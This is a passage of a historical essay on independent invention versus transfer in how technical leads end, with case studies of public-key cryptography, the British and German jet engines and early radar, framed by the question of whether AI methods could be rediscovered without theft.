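# Independent Parallel Invention of the Jet Engine, Radar and the Hydrogen Bomb, and What It Implies for Copying AI Without Theft

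## What counts as independent invention, and how a technical lead ends

Independent invention occurs when two or more parties develop the same technology without learning it from one another. It matters for every valuable technical secret, because security can prevent theft but can't stop a rival from working out the technology on its own. How long does a secret stay with one owner if nobody steals it or gives it away?

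The physicist James Franck and other scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, sent *The Franck Report* (1945) to their government in June 1945, before anyone had tested such a bomb. They argued that others could retrace American steps "within a few years", however hard the United States tried to conceal them. One reason was that scientists already knew the facts on which the bomb rested, according to the conclusions reprinted in La Radioactivité's *The Scientists who opposed dropping atomic bombs on Japan*, so another country could start from those. The other was that the project's staff would scatter to universities once peace came and continue working on closely related problems, which would make secrets hard to keep. Only the first route would count as independent invention, because a country that relied on what the project's staff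 revealed would be learning from the Americans.

Companies and governments now have the same worry about the methods behind the strongest AI models. If rivals can discover those methods on their own, preventing theft protects a lead only until they do.

A lead here is the time between one party reaching a technical stage and a particular rival reaching it. It ends by reinvention if the rival works out the technology itself, without obtaining the leader's design, and by transfer if the rival obtains the leader's design or hardware, whether by gift, sale, publication, capture, recruitment or espionage.

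Transfer includes more than theft, so showing that nobody stole a design does not show that the rival invented it. In American trade-secret law, the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) lists theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty of secrecy and espionage as "improper means" of getting a secret, and exempts reverse engineering and "independent derivation". The law therefore treats a firm that buys a competitor's machine and takes it apart the same as a firm that never saw the machine. That is reasonable if the question is whether anyone wronged the owner, but it doesn't help establish how long a secret would last without copying, because the first firm copied the design and the second invented its own.

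Patent law comes closer. USPTO's *2138 Pre-AIA 35 U.S.C. 102(g)* (2024), a chapter of the American patent office's manual, separates the question of whether someone originated an invention or got it from someone else (derivation) from the question of who had it first (priority). Under this distinction, a rival who comes second can still be an original inventor.

### Four degrees of independence

A rival that never obtains the leader's design may still learn something from the leader. It may know nothing of the leader's work, or it may have news of success, meaning it knows only that someone has made the thing work. It may also have a hint, which is partial information that falls short of a usable design, such as a published patent or a spy's report of an early scheme. If it has the design itself, the lead has ended by transfer.

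Public-key cryptography is one of the clearest historical cases of independent invention in complete ignorance of earlier work. In older ciphers the two sides had to agree on a secret key before they could communicate. In a public-key system the recipient has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and a private key, which is needed to decrypt it. James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had the idea and showed in a classified paper that it was possible, though Schneier calls the scheme thoroughly impractical in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*. Ellis lacked a mathematical operation that is easy to do and hard to undo. Clifford Cocks found one overnight in 1973, six weeks into a job at GCHQ. He recalled in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* that he used two large prime numbers as the private key and their product as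 the public one, since multiplying primes is easy and recovering them from the product is very hard. In 1974 his colleague Malcolm Williamson described another method, which relies on the difficulty of computing logarithms over a finite field.

GCHQ disclosed none of this until 1997, by which time the methods had carried other people's names for two decades. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the equivalent of Williamson's method in 1976, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT published the equivalent of Cocks's soon after. *Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner's history from the US National Security Agency (NSA), confirms that Diffie and Hellman did not know of the British work. It also records how badly GCHQ, which was ahead, misjudged them. Diffie and Hellman presented the general concept at a conference in June 1976 without a workable method. Ellis read their paper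 and wrote in July that they had little idea how to find one, but they found it a month later.

Cases like this seldom come to light because, as Clancy explains in *How common is independent discovery?*, once a discovery is public, the people capable of making it again hear about it and stop trying. This one did only because the British kept their discovery secret long enough for somebody else to make it.

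Photography is an example of news of success prompting an invention. By January 1839, Louis Daguerre, in France, had a way of making permanent images. A friend's letter to the wife of the English astronomer John Herschel, dated 22 January, briefly mentioned Daguerre's experiments with the action of light. According to the International Photography Hall of Fame (IPHF), Herschel made his own photographs within days of reading it. On 30 January, in a *Draft letter* to William Henry Fox Talbot, who had his own process, Herschel mentioned a trial at fixing an image. In a postscript of 13 February in a *Copy letter* to Talbot, he wrote, "I have discovered your secret of fixing [or its] equivalent". But Herschel had found twenty years earlier that hyposulphite of soda dissolves silver salts, which is the chemistry needed to fix a photograph. The letter gave him a reason to use what he already knew,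 and a less prepared person might have got nothing from it.

Porcelain shows how little a hint can help. European merchants imported Chinese porcelain for centuries, and travellers described how it was made. Marco Polo reported that potters heaped up a certain earth and left it to the weather for thirty or forty years before shaping and baking it. With finished cups and accounts like this, European potters managed whiteness, hardness or translucency, but never all three together. They could not tell from a cup which clay went into it or how hot the kiln was, so buying one did not give them the design. American Scientist's *Meissen Chymistry* (2004) credits the breakthrough of 1709 to Johann Friedrich Böttger, an alchemist whom the ruler of Saxony held prisoner. Böttger had local deposits of kaolin, the essential white clay, and kilns hot enough to fire it, and he needed about two years. Saxony's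 lead was much shorter than China's and ended in 1719, when someone made porcelain outside the Saxon works at Meissen.

Some cases fall between news and a hint. Anthropologists use the term "stimulus diffusion" for the spread of a general idea without its details. Jordan (2017), in *Writing*, gives the textbook example of Sequoyah, a Cherokee silversmith who saw that white settlers could communicate by marks on paper. He knew no English and did not know how its letters worked. Starting in 1809, he devised a script for Cherokee in which each sign stands for a syllable. He borrowed some English letter shapes without their sounds, so "K" stands for "tso". He had seen pages of writing, which is more than news, but he learned almost nothing from them about how to build a script.

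Sequoyah's story is well documented, but often there is no such record, and then it may be impossible to settle how independent an invention was. Independence depends on what the inventor knew, which comparing the inventions and their dates cannot prove. Egypt and Sumer, for example, both had writing slightly before 3000 BC. Their scripts look quite different, which suggests separate invention, but the dates are so close that Jordan finds it hard to imagine there was no connection. If there was one, he cannot say which way the idea travelled.

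The Soviet Union had the American design when it built its atomic bomb of 1949, because the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies inside the Manhattan Project had passed technical secrets to Moscow. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a reader's notes on a history of the hydrogen bomb, quotes a newcomer to the Soviet department for atomic espionage who found about 10,000 pages of reports in its safes, most of them classified American documents. Soviet scientists still repeated the work. Their director, Igor Kurchatov, used the American material to check their results, and used those results to judge whether the Americans had planted false information.

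The Moscow Times' *Top 3 Successes of Soviet Economic Espionage* estimates that spies brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by two years. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union in August 1949, a lead of four years. If the estimate is right, the lead would have been about six years without the spies. The six-year figure can only be an estimate, because when a lead ends by transfer, nobody observes how long independent invention would have taken.

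The Soviet team also had more than one kind of information. It learned from Hiroshima that the bomb worked, and days later the American government published an official account of the project, which was at least a hint. It makes sense to class a case by the most informative thing the rival had while it was doing the work. A document that arrives after the rival has solved the problem doesn't count, because it can only confirm the answer.

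### Idea, prototype and fielded system

"Who had it first?" can mean who first had an idea definite enough to build from, a working prototype, or a fielded system, meaning one in working use.

American patent law had to make part of this separation because, until 2013, it gave the patent to the first person to invent rather than the first to file. The USPTO calls the idea stage conception, "the complete performance of the mental part of the inventive act". The idea must be clear enough for a skilled person to carry out without extensive experimentation, and a hope that something might work does not qualify. The later stage, actual reduction to practice, requires the inventor to have built something with every feature of the invention and shown that it works for its purpose, though it need not be commercially satisfactory. An invention could therefore pass this test before any customer would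 buy it or any air force would fly it, so the fielded system needs its own date.

In measuring a lead, a concealed success counts from the day it happened. Patent law is a bad guide on this point, because an inventor who completed an invention and then concealed it could lose priority to a later inventor who did not conceal theirs.

An invented case shows why the stages need separate measurement.

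| Stage | Leader reaches it | Rival reaches it | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | 1950 | 1958 | 8 years |
| Working prototype | 1960 | 1960 | 0 |
| Fielded system | 1966 | 1964 | −2 years |

The lead at each stage is the rival's date minus the leader's. Between stages, it changes by the difference in how long the two parties take to complete the step. The leader in the table spent ten years getting from idea to prototype and the rival spent two, so the lead fell by eight years, to zero. The leader then took six years to field a system and the rival took four, so the rival finished two years ahead. Comparing different stages can produce almost any answer. It can put the leader fourteen years ahead, measured from its idea to the rival's fielded system, or the rival eight years ahead, measured from the rival's idea to the leader's fielded system.

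GCHQ was in a somewhat similar position. Williamson's paper preceded Diffie and Hellman's by two years, so the agency was ahead in ideas, but it fielded nothing at the time. Cocks told Chalkdust that GCHQ thought hard about implementing his method and decided, correctly in his view, that it was too expensive. It would have needed special-purpose hardware and would have run slowly even then, and Ellis's aim had been to save money on distributing keys. Schneier is harsher, saying that the agency had the mathematics but never understood its significance. The two accounts are compatible, since Cocks admits that he did not foresee where the technology would go.

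### Why the unit is a leader–rival pair

A lead also has to be defined against a named rival, because different rivals can get the same invention in different ways. GCHQ's lead over allied intelligence agencies ended when it shared Cocks's method with them, and its lead over Rivest, Shamir and Adleman ended when they found the method themselves. Anyone who counts technologies has to classify public-key cryptography as either shared or reinvented, which is wrong for one of the rivals. Counting leader–rival pairs allows each case to be recorded separately.

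Most of the world got the method from the academics who published it. A bank that adopted it years later neither reinvented it nor got it from GCHQ, so the bank and the academics count as a separate pair, with the academics as leader. If the people who rediscover a secret method publish it, one reinvention is enough to end the secret for everybody. Robert Kibler, an NSA mathematician, predicted this in 1979, when he wrote that the agency's technical advantage would erode "as others discover and disseminate ideas" that only insiders had known.

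Totals need to be treated with care, because a single publication can end a hundred leads on the same day, and those hundred pairs are not a hundred separate pieces of evidence about how secrets get out. Each entry also has to specify the technology as well as the two parties. For example, the hydrogen bomb needs two entries for the United States and the Soviet Union. The Soviet bomb of 1953 was an original invention, according to Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, but historians still dispute where the later design came from. The turbojet, which engineers in Britain and Germany both developed in the 1930s, also needs an entry for each country that acquired it.

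Case histories can show what one rival knew and when. Comparisons across countries and technologies can show which routes recur among the pairs that researchers chose to study. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) defines multiple discoveries as similar discoveries by scientists working independently, at once or years apart. Counts of them can show how common they are only if the counts start from all discoveries, because, as Clancy points out, a list of famous coincidences shows only that coincidence is possible. Experiments can test what capable people manage with restricted information, measurements of AI systems can show how much time separates developers, and mathematical models can show what a given set of assumptions implies.

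## The jet engine in Britain and Germany

The turbojet is a standard example of simultaneous invention. Frank Whittle, an officer in Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF), and Hans von Ohain, a German physicist, worked on separate designs in the 1930s, and both had engines running in 1937. But Whittle's patent had been public since 1931, and von Ohain read a Whittle patent before he built his first working engine. He may have had the idea without knowing of Whittle's work and then had a hint from the patent when he built the engine, so whether he worked independently has to be judged separately for the idea and the engine.

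### How a turbojet works, and why engineers wanted one

HistoryNet describes a turbojet as essentially a duct with a single moving part, a shaft with a compressor at one end and a turbine at the other. The compressor draws in air and squeezes it. Fuel burns in the compressed air, and the hot gas expands through the turbine, turning the shaft that drives the compressor. The gas still has enough energy after the turbine to leave through a nozzle as a fast jet, which pushes the aircraft forward.

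In the 1920s most engineers thought gas turbines would never be much use, because compressing the air takes so much of the turbine's work. Suppose the hot gas could deliver 100 units of work in a perfect turbine, and a perfect compressor would need 50. If both machines are 90 per cent efficient, the turbine delivers 90 units and the compressor takes about 56, which leaves 34. If both are 70 per cent efficient, the turbine delivers 70 and the compressor needs about 71, so the engine can't keep itself turning. Hotter gas would help, but the metals of the time could not withstand the heat.

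Whittle (1945), in *The Whittle Jet Propulsion Gas Turbine*, a lecture to the Institution of Mechanical Engineers, recalled "a curious tendency" to take the low efficiencies of existing machines as inevitable. He thought designers could do much better, and he saw that a gas turbine would have advantages in an aircraft that it lacked in a factory. The cold air at high altitude improves the balance between the work the engine produces and the work it consumes. The aircraft's speed rams air into the intake, which does part of the compression very efficiently. A jet engine's turbine only has to drive the compressor, so turbine losses affect only part of the gas's expansion.

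Propeller aircraft were getting faster only by carrying enormous engines. The power needed to overcome air resistance rises roughly with the cube of speed, so doubling the speed takes about eight times the power. The Italian racing plane that set a record of 440 mph in 1934 had two 12-cylinder engines, one behind the other, that together produced 2,800 horsepower, according to Invention & Technology's *The Jet Plane Is Born*. The speed of sound was a harder limit, because drag climbs steeply near it and the tips of a propeller, which move faster than the aircraft, reach it first.

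In *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980), the historian Edward Constant used the term "presumptive anomaly" for a case where a technology still works well but theory already shows where it will fail. Budrass (2018), in *The hun is not always ahead of us in secret weapons*, explains that by 1930 aerodynamics research had suggested that propellers and conventional wings would become much less efficient at high speeds, while a turbojet would become more efficient. Constant used this to explain why the turbojet came from a handful of people who knew the aerodynamics but worked outside the aero-engine industry, whose own engines were still improving. The anomaly also gives a reason other than copying why several people arrived at the same idea within a few years.

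This account fits Whittle very well. He was thinking about flying at 500 mph in the stratosphere when the RAF's fighters could not reach 150 mph. It fits von Ohain less well, because his complaint about piston engines was their noise and vibration. DPMA's *Hans-Joachim Pabst von Ohain*, the German patent office's profile of him, quotes him as saying, "I thought flying should be elegant." The speed limit probably explains his backing better than it explains his idea, since Ernst Heinkel, the aircraft maker who hired him, cared a great deal about fast aircraft.

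### Two engines by 1937

Whittle discussed jet propulsion and gas turbines in a thesis he wrote as a flight cadet in 1928, but he didn't think of combining them until about eighteen months later. He applied for a patent on 16 January 1930. The Air Ministry, the government department in charge of the RAF, turned the idea down because it considered the practical difficulties of a gas turbine too great. Alan Griffith, a turbine researcher at the Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE), the government's aeronautical laboratory, was among those who advised the ministry to reject it. The ministry saw so little value in the patent that it didn't keep the design secret. Several firms also rejected the idea, and Whittle let the patent lapse rather than pay the renewal fee.

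In May 1935 two former RAF officers persuaded Whittle to try again, and in March 1936 they and an investment bank set up Power Jets with £2,000. Whittle wanted a compressor that would raise the air pressure about fourfold in one stage, though as far as he knew nobody had got beyond two and a half times. He also wanted over 3,000 horsepower from a turbine wheel about 16½ inches across. Power Jets planned to test the compressor, combustion chamber and turbine separately, but decided this would take too long and cost too much, and went straight to a complete engine.

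Whittle's engine first ran on 12 April 1937 and accelerated out of control because fuel had collected in the combustion chamber. This happened several times. By the end of August the engine had reached 13,600 revolutions per minute, against a design speed of 17,750, but its compressor performed poorly and its combustion was worse. Whittle rebuilt it twice. Most of the work went into combustion, and *A Tribute to a Cambridge Engineering Student* (Cohen and Knell, 1996) quotes him on a "heartbreaking period" of two years spent on a system for vaporising the fuel before burning it, which he had to abandon. In June 1939 the Air Ministry's director of scientific research watched the engine run for twenty minutes close to its design speed and became a supporter. The Gloster E.28/39, powered by a Whittle engine, flew for 17 minutes on 15 May 1941.

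Von Ohain had his idea in the autumn of 1933, as a physics student at the University of Göttingen. He paid Max Hahn, a mechanic at the garage that serviced his car, to build a model. The fuel didn't burn properly, so the model would not run without an electric motor. His professor introduced him to Heinkel, who hired both men in the spring of 1936. Von Ohain then got an engine running on hydrogen, which burns easily, and left the combustion of ordinary fuel for later. Solving the combustion problem took about two more years, and on 27 August 1939 his engine powered the first flight by a turbojet aircraft, the Heinkel He 178.

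Historians disagree about when von Ohain's hydrogen engine first ran. *Hans J. P. von Ohain* (Sears, 2002) dates it to March 1937, as von Ohain himself recalled, a month before Whittle's engine. Heinkel recorded September. *A Simplified Chronology of Early Turbojet Development* (University of Cambridge), by Whittle's son Ian, also gives September and places the first run on liquid fuel in March 1938, though it marks that date as unconfirmed. In another version, the engine ran on hydrogen in the spring and on petrol in September, which would explain the two dates.

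A record made at the time would usually count for more than a memory, but dates in this history are easily misreported. Sources also differ on the date of Whittle's first engine run. *Frank Whittle* (Coar, 2002) puts it on 12 March, and *Thesis on the development of the jet engine* (Mortimer) misquotes Whittle's own lecture as giving 13 April.

If von Ohain's engine first ran in March, he was a few weeks ahead of Whittle, and if it first ran in September, he was five months behind. I don't think the date matters much, because the engines were at different stages. Von Ohain was testing the compressor and turbine with a fuel that burned easily, while Whittle's engine burned diesel oil from its first day. Whittle was the first to run an engine on liquid fuel, whichever date is right.

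### The two designs

Both men chose a centrifugal compressor, a spinning wheel that flings air outwards, over an axial compressor, which pushes air straight back through rows of small blades along the shaft. Their first running engines differed in almost every other way.

| Part | Whittle | Von Ohain |
|---|---|---|
| Compressor | Centrifugal wheel drawing in air on both faces | Centrifugal wheel drawing in air on one face |
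| Turbine | Separate bladed wheel; gas passes through it along the line of the shaft | Back of the compressor drum; gas flows inwards towards the shaft |
| Combustion chamber | One long, looping duct | Ring around the drum |
| First fuel | Diesel oil | Hydrogen |
| Construction | Machined forgings for the rotating parts | Largely sheet metal |

The use of a centrifugal compressor in both engines is weak evidence of copying. Cohen and Knell report that Nicholas Cumpsty, who later headed Cambridge's Whittle Laboratory, explained the choice by noting that engineers already understood centrifugal machines from pumps, and that such a compressor gives a useful rise in pressure however bad its aerodynamics are. An axial compressor of the time could easily fail altogether. Two inventors who wanted an engine that would run at all had good reason to make the same choice.

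The difference in turbines is stronger evidence. Von Ohain's arrangement was compact but had so many shortcomings that nobody put it into production, and someone working from Whittle's drawings would have had little reason to replace a better turbine with a worse one. The differences therefore make it unlikely that he copied the layout, but they can't show where he got the general idea of driving a jet engine's compressor with a turbine.

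### What von Ohain knew

Von Ohain told his biographer, Margaret Conner, that when he became interested in jet propulsion in 1933, he didn't know how many people had thought of it before him. In 1935, his patent attorney came across a Whittle patent while preparing his application. Von Ohain read it and had to narrow his claims because Whittle's patent already covered part of what he was claiming. He assumed it was one of the many patents on ideas that nobody was building. "We thought it was not being seriously worked on," he said. The German patent office granted his patent in 1937 because, according to the DPMA, the two concepts differed in important respects.

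It isn't certain which patent he saw. He remembered a monstrous-looking compressor with two air intakes, which resembles the engine Whittle was designing in 1935 and 1936. *Some origins of German jet power* describes the drawing in the 1930 patent as showing an axial compressor feeding a centrifugal one. He may have seen a later patent or confused several. A later patent would be an even less likely source for an idea from 1933.

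The case against von Ohain is that he had plenty of opportunity to hear of Whittle earlier. According to Ian Whittle's chronology, the patent was on public sale from April 1931, and the German Trade Commission in London bought copies and distributed them to research institutes, aircraft makers and engine makers. Mortimer adds that the Berlin patent office registered the patent in mid-August 1931, and that von Ohain arrived at Göttingen's aerodynamic research division in 1932, shortly after the details had reached the division. Mortimer thinks the turbine specialists there must have been intrigued, and that the patent "would have been the gossip of the day".

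That is possible, but it is a guess, and Mortimer names nobody who remembered such a conversation. Ian Whittle has an obvious interest in his father's priority. If their account of how the patent circulated is right, it also shows that the patent had little effect by itself. German firms that already built engines would have had it for about four years before any of them began work on a turbojet, much as the British firms that Frank Whittle approached in 1930 had done nothing with it.

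Later writers have been wrong in both directions. AEROREPORT's *Eighty years of jet powered flight* says that neither Whittle nor von Ohain knew of the other's thoughts, which is too strong if it covers the years when von Ohain was building engines. The Guardian's obituary of von Ohain, *The jet set's other pioneer* (1998), says the Air Ministry published the patents in 1939, which is eight years too late, but it also accepts that he knew of Whittle's work before then.

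Whittle was angry at first and thought that von Ohain had stolen his ideas, according to Grace's Guide's *Frank Whittle*. After the war, von Ohain persuaded him otherwise and they became friends. Whittle's change of mind adds little evidence, since he had no way of knowing what von Ohain had read or heard as a student in Göttingen in 1933. The only evidence for that year is von Ohain's word. He is more credible because he told his biographer about the patent. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Converging Paths of Whittle and von Ohain* (2006) also describes his habit of working out his own ideas before looking at other people's, which fits his account.

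Von Ohain probably had the idea independently, but by the time he built the engine he had a hint from Whittle's patent. The hint does not seem to have helped him much. It did not show that a turbojet would work, because in 1935 nobody had made one work, and von Ohain assumed that nobody was trying. It also did not show him how to burn the fuel, the problem that held up both men for years. Whittle knew everything in the patent, and he still needed two rebuilds and a new combustion system.

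### Griffith, Wagner and the axial engines

Other engineers were working on aircraft gas turbines with axial compressors, which are harder to design but more efficient, and narrower for the same power. Griffith wrote a paper on the theory of turbine design in 1926. *Hermione Giffard's thesis*, a letter by Cowell to an engineering magazine, points out that the RAE began research on axial turbines for aircraft after that paper. It adds that Griffith's papers stayed secret until 1976. If so, German designers could not have learned about axial compressors from them.

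But Griffith wanted his turbine to drive a propeller. The RAE dropped the work in 1930 and, according to Ian Whittle, resumed it in 1936 because Power Jets had started. It switched to jets only in 1939. The manufacturer Metropolitan-Vickers joined the RAE's work in 1937 and tested Britain's first axial jet engine in 1941. Griffith therefore developed his compressor independently of Whittle, but the decision to use it in a jet engine came after Whittle had shown that such an engine could work.

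Herbert Wagner, who ran aircraft development at the German firm Junkers, began studying gas turbines in 1935 or 1936, with an axial compressor and either a propeller or a jet in mind. Mortimer, who is skeptical of German claims to priority, accepts that Wagner's engine owed nothing to von Ohain's. It is harder to say whether it owed anything to Whittle, because Junkers would have been among the firms that received Whittle's patent. In 1938 the German Air Ministry encouraged engine makers to develop axial turbojets. According to Ian Whittle, the ministry did not know that Heinkel already had a jet project. Wagner's team moved to Heinkel in 1939, and Anselm Franz took over jet work at Junkers's engine company. Franz's engine, the Jumo 004, powered Germany's main jet fighter, the Messerschmitt Me 262.

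The British and German axial engines may have had a common origin. According to the AbeBooks description of Dietrich Eckardt's history *Jet Web*, the Swiss-German company Brown Boveri influenced both sides with its knowledge of axial compressors, and there was considerable exchange between countries before the war. If Eckardt is right, British and German engineers started from some of the same expertise, which made it easier for each to work without the other's designs.

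Proposals for turbojets also came from Sweden, the Soviet Union and the United States, though Ian Whittle marks his dates for them as unconfirmed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost* (1982) says that a Briton, a German and an American had reached the same conclusion by 1935. The American, Vladimir Pavlecka, worked for Douglas, which was not interested. For most of the would-be inventors, finding someone to pay for the work seems to have been harder than having the idea.

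Harold Roxbee Cox (later Lord Kings Norton), a British aeronautical engineer, thought that jet engines would have come without Whittle, but "much later". In *A Wrack Behind*, he credits Whittle with giving Britain a technical lead of at least two years. Jet engines may well have come much later to Britain without Whittle, since Power Jets revived the RAE's programme and influenced the other British manufacturers. A long delay is hard to believe for the world as a whole, because Germany flew a jet aircraft in 1939 without British hardware and also had a second line of development, in axial engines.

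### Who made the engines that mattered

Britain started ahead of Germany, but Germany caught up and then took the lead at later stages of development. Britain's early lead had almost no effect on when either air force got a jet fighter.

| Stage | Britain | Germany | British lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | 1929 | 1933 | About 4 years |
| First run | April 1937 | March or September 1937 | −1 to +5 months |
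| First flight | May 1941 | August 1939 | −20 months |
| Fighter in service | July 1944 | July to October 1944 | 0 to 3 months |

Whittle took more than seven years to get from his idea to a running engine, and von Ohain took about four at most. Much of the difference was due to money. Whittle said that "nothing very much happened" for five of those years, while von Ohain had the backing of an aircraft company within three years. Britain had the idea first but lost its lead mainly because it did little to develop it.

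The last row covers a different engine from the rows above it, at least on the German side. The Gloster Meteor's engines descended from Whittle's, but the Me 262 used Franz's. None of von Ohain's engines went into production.

The historian Hermione Giffard argues in her doctoral thesis (2011) and her book *Making Jet Engines in World War II* (2016) that established manufacturers such as Rolls-Royce, rather than Whittle or von Ohain, turned the jet engine into a usable machine. She also argues that the story of two inventors was partly a product of postwar politics. The British government had celebrated Whittle alone, which flattered the country and might help it sell engines. American firms had started with his design, but von Ohain, Wagner and other German specialists moved to the United States after the war, which gave the American military and industry a reason to play up the German achievement.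 The two-inventor story also suited West Germany, which was trying to give its aviation industry a respectable past.

Budrass attacks most of the rest of her book but finds this part convincing. It explains why people told the story in a certain way but doesn't establish whether the story is true. Von Ohain's engine ran and flew, regardless of how anyone used it later.

Mortimer is much harsher about the thesis. He objects that it starts in 1936 instead of 1928, so it omits Whittle's idea and patent, and therefore the question of whether the German work was independent. He says Giffard makes the RAE the hero of the British story and forgets that Power Jets had prompted it to act. He also finds so many factual errors that he calls the thesis "irrelevant as a tool for historical research". That is excessive. One of his examples is that Giffard counts five German firms designing jets at the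 outbreak of war when her text names four, and an error like this doesn't affect her argument about manufacturers. Cowell replied that Mortimer was unfair to Griffith in particular.

Mortimer's conclusion that the work of Whittle and von Ohain "failed to have lasting consequences" is better supported, but it is close to true only of von Ohain. Even there, Budrass notes that in 1943 Max Bentele, an engineer from the Heinkel project, solved a dangerous vibration in the Jumo 004's turbine. Whittle's work did have lasting consequences. He designed Power Jets' W2B engine, which Rolls-Royce made work in quantity. Cohen and Knell record that Power Jets gave complete drawings of the W2B to the other firms, and that it became the Rolls-Royce Welland, which powered the first Meteors.

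Giffard also describes the German engines as poor substitutes, which the Air Ministry in Berlin ordered because they needed smaller amounts of scarce metal, fuel and skilled labour than piston engines. Budrass disputes nearly all of this. Germany lacked the nickel for alloys as heat-resistant as Britain's, so the Jumo 004 had hollow, cooled turbine blades, and mechanics replaced the engine after 25 hours. According to Budrass, this short engine life was a sensible compromise because a Focke-Wulf fighter on the Western front in 1942 lasted only 25 hours on average. German firms built almost 6,500 turbojets by the end of the war, many of them with slave labour, and British firms built about 745.

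The manufacturers matter more than the dispute over credit for understanding how leads end. To mass-produce a jet engine, Junkers needed a general idea that was already in circulation, some of the best aerodynamics in Europe, and a great deal of money, but not Whittle's design or von Ohain's. By late 1944 the company put its development costs at 15.2 million marks, or about £1.4 million, slightly more than Power Jets received from the British government between 1939 and the end of 1943.

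### How other countries got jets

The United States got the turbojet from Britain as a gift. Early in 1941 Roy Shoults, a General Electric representative, went to Britain to look after the turbochargers on American bombers. A turbocharger uses an engine's exhaust to spin a turbine, which drives a compressor, so Shoults was well placed to notice what the British were working on. He and an American officer got permission to inspect the programme, and General Henry Arnold, head of the US Army's air arm, arranged the transfer. On 1 October a disassembled engine left for Washington in the bomb bay of a Liberator, with three people from Power Jets. General Electric also received the drawings of the W2B.

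The first American jet aircraft, the Bell XP-59A, flew in October 1942, one year after the engine arrived and five months before the Meteor. Power Jets had taken almost five years from ordering its first engine to its first flight. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of transfer, because the Americans also had wartime budgets, and General Electric already made compressors, turbines and heat-resistant alloys. According to Invention & Technology, General Electric had two-thirds of a turbojet and lacked only the combustion chamber. But combustion had taken Whittle and von Ohain the most time, and the Americans could start from Whittle's solution. The aircraft was a disappointment, since the best American piston fighters could outrun it.

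According to Budrass, Junkers sold Japan a production licence for the Jumo 004 late in 1944 for 20 million marks. France and the Soviet Union took German engines as spoils of war in 1945. The French based their postwar industry on BMW's turbojet, and the Soviet Union began with the Jumo 004. British and American engineers also studied the German work, but in Ian Whittle's view they found no significant advantage over what they already had.

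The Soviet Union then got better engines from Britain. The University of Cambridge chronology dates Rolls-Royce's sale of its most advanced operational turbojets to 1947, while Cohen and Knell say only that the Soviet Union was "given" the engine shortly after the war. Soviet engineers copied the engine to power the MiG-15 fighter, and the technology then spread to Eastern Europe and China. The Soviet Union did not wait for its own turbojet designer, Arkhip Lyulka, who may have made his first proposal as early as 1937.

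## Radar in eight countries

Radar is a clearer case of independent invention than the turbojet, because more countries developed it and most of them kept it secret from the others. *Radar Origins Worldwide* (Watson, 2009) lists eight countries that had their own radar before the Second World War: the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union, Japan, the Netherlands, France and Italy. Engineers in several of these countries also invented the cavity magnetron, a vacuum tube that produced strong microwaves and made compact, precise radar possible. American and German inventors had patented similar tubes years before the war, but Britain gave the United States its wartime magnetron, and Germany copied one from a crashed British bomber.

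### How pulse radar works

A pulse radar sends out a short burst of radio waves and picks up the small part that an aircraft or ship reflects. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second, and they cover the distance twice, so:

distance = speed of light × echo delay ÷ 2

On 17 June 1935 a British team detected a flying boat 27 km away. An echo from that distance takes 180 microseconds (millionths of a second) to return, because the radio signal travels 54 km there and back at 300,000 km per second. The team measured the delay on an oscilloscope, where a spot of light crosses a screen at a known speed and jumps when an echo arrives.

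Shorter pulses give finer measurements. The British pulse lasted 25 microseconds and was 7.5 km long, so the echoes of two aircraft overlapped if one was less than 3.75 km behind the other. A German set of the same year used pulses of 2 microseconds, which cut that distance to 300 metres. Range depends only weakly on power. Doubling the range takes sixteen times the power, because the waves spread out on the way to the target and the echo spreads out again on the way back.

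Most of the early teams began with a simpler method. They transmitted a steady wave and found that the received signal rose and fell in strength when an aircraft flew nearby, because the reflected wave alternately reinforced and cancelled the direct one. This "beat method" detects an aircraft but does not measure its distance.

### What every team already had

Radar needed no new physics. Heinrich Hertz showed in the 1880s that metal reflects radio waves. In 1904 the German inventor Christian Hülsmeyer demonstrated a device that rang a bell when it detected a ship up to 3 km away, but naval authorities weren't interested and engineers forgot it. *The Cavity Magnetron* (Blanchard, Galati and van Genderen, 2013) says that Henri Gutton, who designed an obstacle detector for the French liner *Normandie* thirty years later, had never heard of Hülsmeyer's device.

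The idea of using pulses came from research on the ionosphere, the layer of the upper atmosphere that reflects radio waves. In 1924 Leo Young and Lawrence Hyland built a pulse transmitter for two American physicists who wanted to measure the ionosphere's height. Ten years later Young suggested pulses for the US Navy's radar. In Britain, Robert Watson-Watt ran a government radio station whose staff studied the ionosphere and used oscilloscopes to find the direction of thunderstorms.

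Many radar parts were sold commercially. The German company GEMA bought its first transmitting tubes from Philips in the Netherlands and used "acorn" receiving tubes from the American company RCA. Dutch and Soviet engineers used acorn tubes too.

People also kept discovering the beat effect by accident. US Navy engineers noticed a steamer on the Potomac disturbing their signals in 1922, and an aircraft doing the same in 1930. British Post Office engineers, researchers at Bell Laboratories in the United States, and the Italian radio pioneer Guglielmo Marconi had all noticed similar disturbances by 1933. In 1938 a Japanese engineer preparing to televise the Tokyo Olympics found that aircraft from a nearby airfield blurred his pictures.

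Most of these countries wanted to use the effect to detect bombers. Their air defences relied on large horns that picked up engine noise, and faster aircraft were making the horns useless. Sound takes about 30 seconds to travel 10 km, and in that time a bomber flying at 360 km/h moves 3 km. The International Union of Radio Science's *Radio Science Bulletin* (2016) describes how this problem led Soviet artillery officers to look for a radio method. Navies wanted a way to find ships at night and in fog.

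| Country | First detection by radio | First working pulse set | First fielded set |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1922 (ship) and 1930 (aircraft), by chance | December 1934 | 1939, on the battleship *New York* |
| Britain | 1931–32, by chance; February 1935, in a test | June 1935 | 1938, first Chain Home stations |
| Germany | June 1934 (ship); October 1934 (aircraft) | May 1935 | By 1939, Seetakt for ships and Freya for air warning |
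| Soviet Union | January 1934 (aircraft) | By 1938 | 1940, RUS-1 |
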